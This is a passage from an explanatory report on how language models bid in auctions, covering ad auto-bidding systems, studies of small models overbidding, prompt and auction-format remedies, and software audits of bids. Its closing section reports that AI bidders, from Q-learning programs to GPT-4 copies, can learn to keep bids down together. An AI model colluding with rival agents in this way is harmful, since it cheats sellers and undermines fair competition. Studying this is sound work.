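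The bidding system estimates what each impression is worth and multiplies that estimate by a set number, the multiplier, to get its bid. Suppose an advertiser will pay $20 per sale and a viewer has a 0.5% chance of buying. The impression is worth 10 cents, so with a multiplier of 0.6 the system bids 6 cents. According to *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), current systems adjust their multipliers only about every 30 minutes, which leaves enough time for a language model to help.

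The multiplier matters because the budget is limited. Suppose the advertiser has $1,000 for the day. With a multiplier of 1, it might pay an average of $16 per sale and run out of money at midday after about 62 sales. With a multiplier of 0.6, it wins auctions less often but might pay only $10 per sale, so the budget lasts all day and brings in 100 sales. The first multiplier is too high even though its sales cost less than the target. The advertiser is overbidding here if its multiplier is higher than the one that gets the most sales from the budget.

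For slower decisions, such as how much to bid for a search keyword or a whole campaign, platforms often supply a bid landscape, which is a table of the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid. The advertiser or its agent then chooses a bid from it.

### What rivals know about viewers

An impression's value is partly private, since someone looking for running shoes is worth more to a shoe shop than to a bank. But some viewers are worth more to every advertiser because they have more money to spend, and some are worthless to all because they are automated programs, or bots. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, therefore model the value to advertiser i as

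C × Mᵢ,

where C is the viewer's quality for all advertisers and Mᵢ is how well the viewer matches that particular one.

Advertisers who want an immediate click or sale can learn from past results which impressions are valuable, but brand advertisers, who want people to remember them, get much less feedback. Suppose half of viewers are worth 10 cents to a brand advertiser and half are worth 2 cents, but it can't tell them apart. A rival that can tell them apart values every viewer 20% more, so in a second-price auction it bids 12 cents for the first group and 2.4 cents for the second. If the brand advertiser bids its average value of 6 cents, it wins only the 2-cent viewers and pays 2.4 cents for each. iBuyers face the same adverse selection, except that the better-informed party is the seller instead of a rival bidder.

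The fear of such losses can also hurt the seller. *Peaches, Lemons, and Cookies* (Abraham, Athey and colleagues, 2016) studies auctions in which some bidders have cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. If only one bidder can recognise bots, it bids full value for human visitors. An uninformed rival then never wins a good impression for less than it is worth, but may overpay for a bot. In theory, the uninformed bidders in a second-price auction therefore offer no more than a bot is worth, even if bots are rare. The seller loses much less in a first-price auction, or when the cookies identify a few unusually good viewers instead of bots.

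*Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) argues that advertisers mainly lack information about how well an impression suits them, rather than about its general quality. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) shows that winning can then even be good news about the impression's value to the winner. For example, if a luxury hotel bids little for a viewer, that viewer may be the person a budget hotel is looking for.

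No published study appears to have tested whether language models account for what rivals know when bidding in advertising auctions. The most detailed test of their bidding used a setup in which they did not need to.

### Choosing from a menu of bids

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave six small reasoning models a bid landscape and a known private value. The prompt describes a first-price auction, lists five or seven possible bids in random order, and gives the formula for expected profit:

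(value − bid) × chance of winning.

The model only has to apply the formula to each bid and choose the best result. Here is an invented menu for something worth $200 to the bidder:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 15% | $100 | $15 |
| $120 | 30% | $80 | $24 |
| $140 | 55% | $60 | $33 |
| $160 | 70% | $40 | $28 |
| $180 | 90% | $20 | $18 |

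A bid of $140 has the greatest expected profit, at $33. A bid of $180 wins much more often, but its expected profit is $18. Every available bid is below the bidder's value, so overbidding here means bidding more than the amount that maximizes expected profit.

Khaleti and colleagues made 216 menus of bids from the closing prices of eBay auctions for Palm Pilot handheld computers, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and another 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market with 48 automated bidders. The stated chance of winning with each bid was the share of earlier auctions that the bid would have won. The researchers scored the models' choices on a separate set of auctions. Each model saw every menu in three different orders, which gave 648 decisions per market.

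The models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and are far smaller than the leading commercial models. In the main test, each wrote exactly 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working before answering. The table shows the results on the eBay menus, with losses measured against the bids a simple calculator would choose.

| Model | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that were the highest bid | Profit lost | Share of that loss from choosing the highest bid |
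|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 14% | 44% | 11% | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 40% | 14% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 48% | 14% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 48% | 17% | 68% |
| Phi-mini | 58% | 22% | 16% | 37% |
| Granite-8B | 46% | 20% | 7% | 26% |

If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, 17% to 19% of those answers would have been the highest bid. The DeepSeek and Qwen models chose it more than twice as often. The bid's position on the menu doesn't explain this, because the order was random and these models were less likely to choose a wrong bid if it came first or last. All six models were also less likely to reject the best bid when it was the highest on the menu. However, Granite showed little sign of favouring high bids, and on the advertising menus only 11% of its wrong answers were the highest bid.

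The profit figures depend mostly on the expensive watches, and by that measure Granite did much better than Qwen3-14B. When every decision counts equally, Granite did slightly worse than Qwen3-14B, and the models scored 3% to 15% below the calculator.

### Where the working went wrong

Khaleti and colleagues used software to read the models' working and find where each mistake arose. Arithmetic errors accounted for at most 5% of the shortfall for five of the models, and 22% for Granite. Most of the shortfall came from mistakes made after a model had written down the correct profit for the best bid.

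Sometimes a model reached the limit on its working before it had finished the list of bids. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly ranked the best bid first but was still calculating another when it was cut off, and it answered with the highest bid instead. When it was allowed to continue, it finished the list and chose correctly. Such cases made up 39% to 63% of the shortfall for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

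In other cases, a model finished the list, ranked the best bid first and then chose a different one. These errors accounted for 18% to 23% of the shortfall for the Qwen models, 48% for DeepSeek, 61% for Granite and 82% for Phi-mini. But Phi-mini's figure is misleading because the researchers asked for its answer before it had formally ended its reasoning. When Phi-mini stated a choice in its reasoning, that choice was right 94% of the time, but its final answer was right only 55% of the time.

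The loss of 7% to 17% applies to models under a tight limit on how much they could write. Most of it disappeared for the five models that the researchers allowed to write up to 4,096 tokens. Without any written reasoning, five of the six models did worse on the advertising menus than a bidder choosing at random.

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also bid too high in the earlier private-value auctions, where they might have misjudged their rivals. In the advertising auctions, however, the prompt stated the probability of beating the other bidders. A model can evidently overbid even when it knows the item's value and doesn't need to predict other bids.

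Khaleti and colleagues compare the preference for high bids to a pull towards the option most likely to win. Risk aversion would have a similar effect, but it may not be strong enough to explain the bids. A bidder who cares about the square root of its profit, as in the earlier example, would choose $160 from the invented menu rather than $180. Risk aversion also doesn't explain why a model would calculate expected profits, rank them correctly and then ignore the ranking.

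The cost also depends on the auction's rules. The figures are calculated for first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. This format has spread in display advertising. On eBay itself, the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so most of these high bids would have done little harm.

The seller gains most of what the bidder loses. When rivals bid the equilibrium amount, replacing the models' choices with the calculator's would cut the seller's revenue by $13 to $55 per decision. A platform that earns money from bids and also runs agents for bidders therefore has little incentive to correct this error.

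Nobody has yet run this test on larger models. They would probably do better, since even GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions with private values. But real campaigns also involve budgets and changing competition, and Khaleti and colleagues expect the models they tested to lose at least as much under those conditions.

### Language models inside automated bidding

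Companies that use language models in automated bidding seldom let them set bids directly. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, tested direct bidding on AuctionNet by prompting a model to reason about a campaign and then adjust its bids. They compared the prompted model with their own hybrid system, LBM, and with a Decision Transformer, a numerical model that learns from past bidding records.

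| | Budget spent | Average cost per sale, as a share of the target | Value of sales | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 74% | 88% | 289 | 286 |
| Decision Transformer | 88% | 90% | 364 | 329 |
| LBM before fine-tuning | 98% | 102% | 376 | 320 |
| LBM after fine-tuning | 94% | 96% | 382 | 348 |

The score is the value of the sales minus a penalty for campaigns that exceed their target cost. The prompted model incurred almost no penalty, so it rarely overpaid. It lost by bidding too cautiously and missing sales it could have afforded.

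Li and colleagues give several reasons for this poor result. Rival bids are often very close, so small errors matter. Language models have had little training on bidding records. They also handle long lists of figures inefficiently, since a number such as 12.34 can take five tokens and a campaign's history can take thousands.

LBM uses two language models. The larger one reads a summary of recent results and writes advice, such as to raise or lower bids. The smaller one uses this advice and the detailed figures to set the multiplier. A separate component converts the figures into a form the smaller model can process without spelling out each digit.

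Before fine-tuning, LBM won more sales than the Decision Transformer but scored lower because it overpaid more often. Fine-tuning taught the larger model to favour advice that led to better estimated results. This reduced the overspending, and LBM became more likely to lower its bids when costs exceeded the target.

In the final results, LBM scored 6% higher than the standard Decision Transformer, but only about 1.5% higher than a version whose training gave more weight to costs. Using a larger model to write the advice made almost no difference. All these results come from simulated auctions based on past data.

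Zhu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when text replaces numbers in *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding*. They used a language model to turn descriptions such as "Budget: 80%" into numerical codes, then tried to predict the bidding decisions in past records. The text explained 12% of the variation in those decisions, while the original figures explained 88%. Simply joining the two explained 85%, and the best method of combining them explained only 88.6%.

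The bidding system SemBid adds short sentences about the campaign's goal, recent results and strategy to a Decision Transformer. With a normal budget and frequent sales, it scored 412 in simulation, compared with 356 without the sentences and 392 for the best rival method. Most of the gain came from strategy advice such as "Budget is sufficient; bid aggressively". The advice comes from fixed templates and the language model only encodes it, so the improvement may be due more to sensible rules of thumb than to the model's judgement. Bare commands to bid higher or lower made the system perform worse than it did with no text.

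The best evidence from a live market comes from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In *LangBP*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems went straight from written advice to a bid, which made it hard to tell bad advice from bad execution. In LangBP, a language model with only 0.8 billion parameters writes a strategy for each campaign once an hour. A numerical model predicts the state the campaign should reach under that strategy, calculates the bid needed to reach it, and updates the bids every ten minutes. After an auction, the system can also charge an advertiser less than the auction price to make up for earlier overspending.

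JD.com compared LangBP with its existing system for seven days, on campaigns where advertisers set a budget and a target return. With LangBP, spending rose by 1.86% and the value delivered to advertisers rose by 3.34%, so each unit of spending bought about 1.5% more value. The share of campaigns that finished within 20% of their target return rose by 1.83 percentage points. Ding and colleagues say the test had enough traffic for reliable measurement, but they give no margins of error.

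The existing system already combined bidding with refunds, so refunds alone can't explain the improvement. But LangBP also changed the numerical model, and the live test doesn't show how much the language model contributed. In simulation, removing its written explanations while keeping its basic instructions lowered the score by less than 3%.

### Agents with access to live accounts

Advertisers can now also connect general-purpose language models to their own accounts. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all offer official connectors. Some only let an agent read reports, while others also let it make changes. *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* (Vallaeys, 2026) describes how agents can already pause campaigns through Google Ads connectors and warns of what can happen without safeguards.

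Neither the platforms nor established news organisations appear to have published profits or losses for accounts run by such agents, so we don't know whether the agents overpay or how they compare with the platforms' own automated bidding.

*Business Arena* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated marketplace. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified that its adverts were losing money, stopped two campaigns and cut the remaining one to $2 a day. That campaign then earned $151.82 after advertising costs. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 also identified what its adverts were earning, but was less disciplined in adjusting its spending. This is a single example, not an average over many campaigns.

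In real accounts, an agent also has to wait after paying for an advert to learn whether it worked. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists this delay among the main difficulties, along with confident mistakes and too many false alarms. Suppose a campaign costs $100 a day and each day's adverts eventually earn $150, but half of that arrives a week later. An agent that checks the next day sees earnings of $75 and may stop a profitable campaign. If it waits a week, it can spend $700 on a campaign that never becomes profitable.

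## What reduces overpayment by bidding agents?

Researchers have improved language models' bids by changing the auction and by changing the agent. Nearly all of this work concerns private-value auctions, where the agent knows what the item is worth to it. Auction theory offers several safeguards against the winner's curse, but no published study appears to have tested them on language models.

### Bidding against a clock

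GPT-4o bids much more accurately in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction, although the best strategy is the same in both. When Shah and colleagues compared the two formats using correlated private values, GPT-4o's average error was 10.7% with sealed bids and 0.8% with a clock. The error was 0.5% in a clock auction where bidders weren't told when a rival left. People also bid more accurately with a clock. Their error fell from about 9.3% to 3.5% in the researchers' reconstruction of an earlier experiment.

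These clock figures leave out the winner, because the auction ends before the winner drops out. An agent that would have stayed past its value can therefore go undetected, although it has not overpaid if the price stopped below that value.

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested a clock auction on four models. Three copies of a model bid against one another, each with a value between $0 and $49. The price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders could not see when others dropped out. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value. The last column is for sealed bids with a prompt that explained what happens if the bidder wins or loses.

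| Average bid minus value | Sealed bid | Clock | Sealed bid, outcomes laid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | no clear change |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | −$0.5 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | −$0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | −$2.3 |

A clock auction is easier because the bidder can see that the right choice is safe without thinking about what rivals might do. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a bidder and the price has reached 50. Leaving now earns nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at 80 earns nothing at worst and may bring a profit. Once the price reaches 80, staying can no longer earn anything and could lead to a loss. At every price, the worst result of following the rule "stay until 80, then leave" is at least as good as the best result of breaking it. The economist Shengwu Li calls auctions with this property obviously strategy-proof.

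A sealed second-price auction lacks this property. If the item is worth 80 to a bidder, a bid of 80 might win nothing, while a bid of 70 might win at a price of 10 and earn 70. To see that 80 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids.

Language models don't seem to need to understand the argument for a bidding rule to benefit from it. In Zhu and colleagues' clock auctions, Claude's exits were off by an average of $0.27 when its written plan included the rule of staying in while the price was below its value for the item, and by $0.43 when the plan didn't.

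In second-price auctions the models mostly bid too low, so the clock format corrected underbidding more than overpayment. It could reduce overpayment if it replaced a first-price auction. In the earlier example, where three bidders each offer 85% of their value, switching to a clock auction would raise the winner's average profit from about 11 to 25 if every bidder dropped out when the price reached their value. But it would also cut the seller's average revenue from about 64 to 50, and the seller usually chooses the format.

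Clock auctions also require many more decisions. With steps of 50 cents, an agent must answer about 50 times to reach a price of $25. GPT-5-mini never completed Shah and colleagues' clock procedure, because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each step.

### Describing a sealed auction as a clock

A simpler option is to keep the sealed bid but describe it to the model as a clock auction. Shah and colleagues tell the model that its bid will serve as an automatic exit price on a simulated clock, which rises from zero until only one bidder is left. The winner and the price are the same as in an ordinary second-price auction.

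This description improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but worsened those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been the closest of the three to bidding its value. It also cut Gemma's average error from 26.3% to 13.5%, though only 22% of Gemma's bids were then within 2% of its value.

Across these four models, Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish the average effect from chance, so an owner who wants to use such a description should test it on the model that will bid.

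### Other changes to the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tried 20 prompt changes in sealed second-price auctions. For some of these changes, the table gives the average distance between bid and value, counting overbids and underbids alike.

| Addition or change to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bidder wins or loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
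| States that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the highest rival bid as the "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what rivals will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two most useful additions were information about the rules. Both reduced the average error of all four models, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for testing all 20 changes.

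The same approach worked outside auctions. Zhu and colleagues had the models rank schools under an admissions procedure in which an honest ranking is always best. The models' ranking errors fell from 4.2% to 0.2% when the researchers told them that being rejected by one school does not hurt an applicant's chances at the next.

Asking models to think more was less reliable. When the prompt asked about rivals' bids, models bid further below their values, even though rivals' bids do not affect the best bid in this format. Giving models a risk-seeking role had little effect on most of them, but led Claude to bid $8.40 above its value on average.

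In the 2025 version of their paper, Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4 models to pick a possible bid, predict how others would bid, and consider what would happen if they raised or lowered their own. This prompt helped more than describing the auction as a clock or using the "price to win" wording, though those helped too. The September 2026 revision no longer reports this result. Since the "price to win" wording did not help in Zhu and colleagues' larger test, the 2025 findings are weak support for using any of these prompts.

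The 2025 version also tested direct advice. The models bid better when told that economists recommend bidding one's value. False advice to bid half their value made them bid badly, though they began trying other strategies after seeing the results.

### Stock plans

Each model in *Engineering Simplicity* wrote a short plan before bidding. Zhu and colleagues sorted about 14,000 plans for sealed second-price auctions by their wording and found that the models relied on a few stock plans.

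The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This was the main plan in 63% of Gemini's cases, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Bidding below value makes sense in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing a profitable purchase.

GPT-4o stated an intention to bid below its value in most of its plans for every auction format (66% for first-price, 68% for second-price and 60% for third-price). Its bids averaged 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second- and third-price auctions. These plans fit the earlier explanation of why it overbids in first-price auctions but underbids in second-price ones.

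Gemma's most common plan was to bid low to avoid overpaying. In 30% of cases, Claude planned to bid aggressively to improve its chances of winning. Other plans started from a guess about rivals' bids or from an arbitrary figure such as half the item's value, as when Gemini bid $8.50 for an item worth $17 to it. The largest errors came from plans with no rule relating the bid to the bidder's value.

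The models nearly always followed their plans. When a plan included an amount, the correlation between that amount and the bid was at least 0.97. Reading the plan can therefore reveal a bad bid before the agent submits it.

But plans don't reliably show whether a new prompt has worked. None of the 600 plans written after the statement about winning and paying repeated its point, even though the bids improved. Asking for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, with no clear improvement in the bids. Comparing the bids with a known best answer is a better test.

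### Newer models

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no errors under the standard description. Their bids were within 3 cents of value on average, so better prompts could barely improve them.

An unfamiliar description could still cause large errors. With the "price to win" wording, Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, two-thirds of value, but applied it to a second-price auction. A model that can do the mathematics may still need a check that it has identified the payment rule.

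### More room to reason

In tests by Khaleti and colleagues, small models given a bid landscape chose bids that were too high, often because a limit cut off their working. The researchers tried three remedies and measured how far each one raised a model's score from its level without written reasoning (0%) towards the calculator's score (100%).

| Share of the calculator's lead recovered on the eBay menus | 768 tokens | 768 tokens, reasoning closed first | Up to 4,096 tokens | 768 tokens, with audit |
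|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Phi-mini | 42% | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 72% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 77% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Granite-8B | 65% | 70% | not tested | 84% |

Raising the limit on reasoning length was the simplest fix. The five models tested with the higher limit recovered 91% to 100% of the lead. The DeepSeek and Qwen models typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens, which cost roughly half a cent to one cent per decision. Even on the least profitable menu, the best bid had an expected profit of $1.75, so a tight limit can lose far more money than it saves.

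The models gained almost nothing from their first 256 tokens of reasoning. Asking them to finish by listing every bid's expected profit didn't help either. With the limit of 768 tokens, this instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's recovery by 22 percentage points, largely because the longer answers exceeded the limit.

The second remedy, which the main test did not use, is to end the model's reasoning before asking for its answer. The software inserts the marker the model normally uses to end its reasoning, then asks for a choice. This doubled Phi-mini's recovery on the eBay menus and raised it from 24% to 81% on the advertising menus. Most of the other models gained less, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing.

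### Checking a bid against the agent's own numbers

The third remedy is to audit the model's decisions with software. The software reads the expected profit that the model wrote down for each bid and flags the decision if the model didn't choose the bid with the highest one. It doesn't have to calculate any profits itself. For example, it would flag an agent that calculated an expected profit of $33 from bidding $140 and $18 from bidding $180, then submitted $180.

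The audit caught 53% to 88% of wrong bids, depending on the model, and 58% to 89% of the bids it flagged were wrong. When Khaleti and colleagues replaced every flagged bid with the calculator's choice, recovery rose to between 84% and 100%. When they could replace only 20% of bids, choosing them by audit recovered 89% of the lead on average, compared with 74% for choosing at random. The audit also worked on the advertising menus without adjustment.

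These results depend on having a correct bid to substitute. An owner with a reliable calculator could use it for every decision and recover the whole lead. Khaleti and colleagues reply that real agents also weigh budgets and other goals that a simple calculator leaves out, and that a company may be unable to change the agent it runs. In such cases, however, someone must review the flagged bids, and the study doesn't estimate the cost of this review or how often reviewers would be right.

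The audit also can't detect a wrong valuation. If an agent treats a signal of 107 as the item's value, calculates the expected profit of each bid from it and picks the bid with the highest, its numbers will be consistent and the bid will pass.

### Why these remedies may not cure the winner's curse

When the item has a common value, bidders in a clock auction no longer have a safe rule for when to drop out. A bidder with a signal of 107 does not know whether the item is worth 107 or 97, so staying in at a price of 100 could lead to a profit or a loss. If bidders cannot see each other drop out and each stays in until the price reaches their signal, the winner loses as much on average as when everyone bids their signal in a sealed second-price auction.

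An open clock can help if bidders see rivals drop out early and use that information to infer that those rivals had low signals. The private-value tests cannot show whether language models would do this, because a bidder that already knows its own value learns nothing useful from a rival's exit, and Shah and colleagues ran their common-value auctions only with sealed bids. Human beginners lost less with an open clock but still lost money.

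Prompts that encourage a model to bid its full value could make the winner's curse worse. In Shah and colleagues' second-price common-value auctions, GPT-4o bid below its signal. If a prompt had led every bidder to bid its full signal, the winner's average result would have fallen from a profit of 1.30 to a loss of 4 with four bidders, and from a loss of 2.83 to a loss of 10 with seven. In such an auction, a bid still determines whether the bidder wins and not what it pays, but that is no longer a reason to bid the signal given in the prompt.

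### Corrections and ceilings for uncertain values

In theory, a bidder should subtract the expected overestimate from its estimate of the item's value before bidding. The earlier formula gives an expected overestimate of 7.2 in a first-price auction with four bidders and e = 12. Software could calculate the reduced estimate and reject any bid above it, though the agent should normally bid less than this limit to make a profit.

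The correct deduction depends on the number of bidders. If every bidder deducts 7.2 because it expects four bidders, but seven take part, the winner loses an average of 1.8. A safer ceiling is the signal minus the largest possible error, which is 12 here. A bidder that never bids above this ceiling can't lose money, however many rivals it has. The equilibrium bid in this design is about equal to the ceiling.

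A correct formula can set the wrong bid limit when its assumptions don't hold. In Shah and colleagues' auctions, the item's value lay between 20 and 29, and the noise was up to 20 in either direction. With four bidders, the formula would limit an agent with a signal of 20 to a bid of 8, although the item is always worth at least 20. With a signal of 40, the limit would be 28, although the item is worth only 23.9 on average if that signal is the highest. The software should use the actual range and noise to calculate the item's expected value given a win.

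A cruder ceiling is the item's highest possible value. It would have blocked GPT-4o's bids above 29 in those auctions, but a bidder who won with a bid of 29 would still lose 4.5 on average.

Real buyers also have to estimate how large their agent's errors are. As with Zillow's homes, a fair estimate has to include the items that the agent assessed but didn't buy. Even then, lowering bids to account for selection wouldn't correct errors that bidders share from using the same model.

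Correcting bids in software may be safer than warning the agent. The prompt about worst cases changed what models wrote without clearly improving their bids. Many of Ngangoué and Schotter's human participants also bid too much, even after learning the item's average value when their signal was the highest. A software limit works whether or not the agent understands the reason for it. In the bargaining experiment, where values were known, a similar limit blocked a loss-making deal involving Claude Sonnet 5.

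Public information is another remedy, such as an independent appraisal that a seller publishes or a buyer pays for. In Kagel and Levin's large groups, announcing the lowest signal lowered the prices people paid. Language models may not use public information as well, though, since GPT-4o seems not to have used the range of possible values in its prompt.

Feedback is the closest thing to a tested remedy, and it made the winner's curse less severe in *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*. But an agent that learns this way has to lose money first, and it may not learn to bid further below its estimate when the estimate is less certain or when more rivals are bidding.

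## Do language-model bidders keep bids down together?

An agent that learns from past auctions may bid less simply because it has overpaid. But it may also learn that prices stay low as long as neither it nor its rivals bid aggressively, which benefits the buyers at the seller's expense. In a few simulated auctions, language models have obtained better prices than they should under competition. The size of this advantage depended heavily on the prompt and the number of bidders, and in one experiment the prompt recommended cooperation.

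### Why repeated auctions invite low bids

Suppose two companies bid for the same kind of item every day in a first-price auction. The item is worth 100 to each of them, and both know this. Bids must be multiples of 5, from 5 to 95, and a coin toss settles ties.

In the earlier private-value auctions, a bidder with one rival should bid half its value, because the rival's value is often low. Here each company knows that the other can afford to bid almost 100, so in a single auction both bid 95. If they both bid 50 instead, each would earn 25 on average, but either could earn 45 by bidding 55.

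Repeating the auction gives the companies a reason to keep their bids low. Suppose both bid 5 as long as neither has ever bid more, and both switch to 95 for good once either has. While they keep to 5, each wins half the time and earns 47.5 a day on average. A company that bids 10 one day wins for certain and earns 90, or 42.5 more than that average. From the next day on, it averages only 2.5 a day, or 45 less than if both had kept to 5. The threat to switch is believable because a company whose rival bids 95 can do no better than to bid 95 too.

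Whether it pays to raise a bid depends on how much a company cares about later profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is what a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth today. Low bidding can last if

42.5 ≤ 45 × δ/(1 − δ),

which requires a δ of at least 0.49. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, derive the general condition and find that the threshold approaches one half as the steps between bids get smaller. Companies that meet every day value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so they pass this test easily.

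This works only if the companies can see each other's bids. If the auctioneer announces only the winner, they can take turns winning instead. One bids 10 and the other 5, and they swap the next day. This requires more patience, with a δ of about 0.62 when the steps are small, because the company whose turn it is to lose earns nothing that day and could take the whole profit by raising its bid.

Taking turns is far easier in a second-price auction. The company whose turn it is to win can bid 95 and still pay only 5, while a rival who tried to win out of turn would have to pay 95. In this example, a δ of 0.03 is enough.

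If both companies know when the auctions will end, neither should bid low on any day. On the last day they have no future profits to lose, so both bid 95. Bidding low the day before therefore can't keep the last day's bids low, so both bid 95 then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Bidders who collude when their values change from day to day must also work out who should win each item, and each may have a reason to misstate its value. In *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions*, Zhang (2022) works out the best scheme that a ring of colluding bidders can enforce by threatening to end their cooperation. Zhang also examines how a seller can counter the ring with a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.

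### Low bids without threats

Programs much simpler than language models can end up bidding low without making any threats. Banchio and Skrzypacz showed this with Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running score for each possible bid. Two Q-learning programs took part in auctions like the ones above, with the same 19 possible bids relative to value. After each auction, a program updates the score of the bid it made:

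new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × best current score).

The program usually makes the bid with the highest score but occasionally tries another at random. These random bids become rarer as the auctions go on.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. By the end, the average price in second-price auctions was 95% of the item's value, as expected when bidders compete, but in first-price auctions it was only 24%.

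The theory of repeated auctions doesn't explain this difference, since it predicts that low bidding is about as easy to sustain in second-price auctions, or easier if bidders take turns. These programs also keep no record of past bids, so they can't deliberately punish a rival for bidding more.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the way the programs experiment with different bids. Suppose the item is worth 100 and both programs bid 30, so each earns 35 on average. One of them tries 35, wins every time and earns 65. Its rival now earns nothing by bidding 30, so it tries other bids until it also reaches 35. Each program then earns only 32.5 on average. The first program's score for 30 still reflects the time when that bid won half the auctions, so 30 soon looks better than 35 and the program goes back to it. If the rival happens to lower its bid to 30 at about the same time, both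 are bidding 30 again.

This works because a winner in a first-price auction does best by bidding just one step above its rival, which keeps the two bids close together. In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 30 pays 30 whether it bids 35 or 90. It has no reason to lower its bid, so the rival may have to raise its own bid a lot before it wins again. The two bids next meet at a higher price, and eventually both reach 95.

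Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. The programs competed fully even without a best bid that doesn't depend on what rivals do, a feature of second-price auctions that might make them easier to learn. They did so when the price was a blend of the two bids that depended mostly on the lower one. Limiting the programs to trying bids one step up or down made little difference. When the programs started at 40, the price rose to the competitive level in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price ones. Only an artificial push towards low bids brought prices down in second-price auctions too.

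The programs seldom reached the lowest possible price, 5. While they were still bidding more or less at random, a bid of 5 hardly ever won, so they learned to avoid it before they could discover that they would profit most if they all bid 5. They settled on 5 more often when Banchio and Skrzypacz let them bid below zero, because a negative bid amounted to sitting out the auction and gave a bid of 5 more chances to win.

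### What bidders learn after the auction

Sellers can break this cycle by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. In the example, once the rival has moved up to 35, a bid of 30 would have earned nothing, so the score for 30 falls and the program is not drawn back to it. With this information, the programs in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions bid about 90.

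Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that this could backfire with programs that remember past bids, because the information also helps those programs notice when a rival has raised its bid. Language models can easily keep a record of past bids in their prompts.

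Other studies suggest that the low prices depend on the details of the programs:

- In Banchio and Skrzypacz's own tests, adding a third bidder made low prices harder to sustain. Low prices returned when the programs gave even more weight to future profits, with a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99.
- Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in a class of games that includes these auctions, Q-learning programs without memory must eventually compete if they keep experimenting. However, the time this takes grows extremely fast as the discount factor rises, so low prices could outlast any real market.
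- *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) cites an analysis showing that another family of learning algorithms, called mean-based, reaches the competitive equilibrium in a similar auction. These algorithms favour the bids that would have earned the most on average so far.

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) challenges the contrast between the two formats more directly. Rawat varied ten features of Q-learning auctions at once, including the learning rate, the discount factor and whether programs updated all their scores. When the item's value was constant, the auction format made almost no difference on average. The number of bidders mattered most, with an effect of about 11% of average revenue. The two results are compatible because a large difference under some settings can disappear in an average over many.

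Rawat also tested programs that adjust their bids to make a budget last, as many advertising systems do. With these bidders, first-price auctions earned the seller more than second-price ones. A seller that switched to second-price rules to prevent collusion could therefore earn less if its bidders were only managing their budgets.

### Two GPT-4 bidders

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models don't need thousands of auctions to learn to bid sensibly, and they can reason about how a rival will respond. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested two copies of GPT-4 in repeated first-price auctions modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's.

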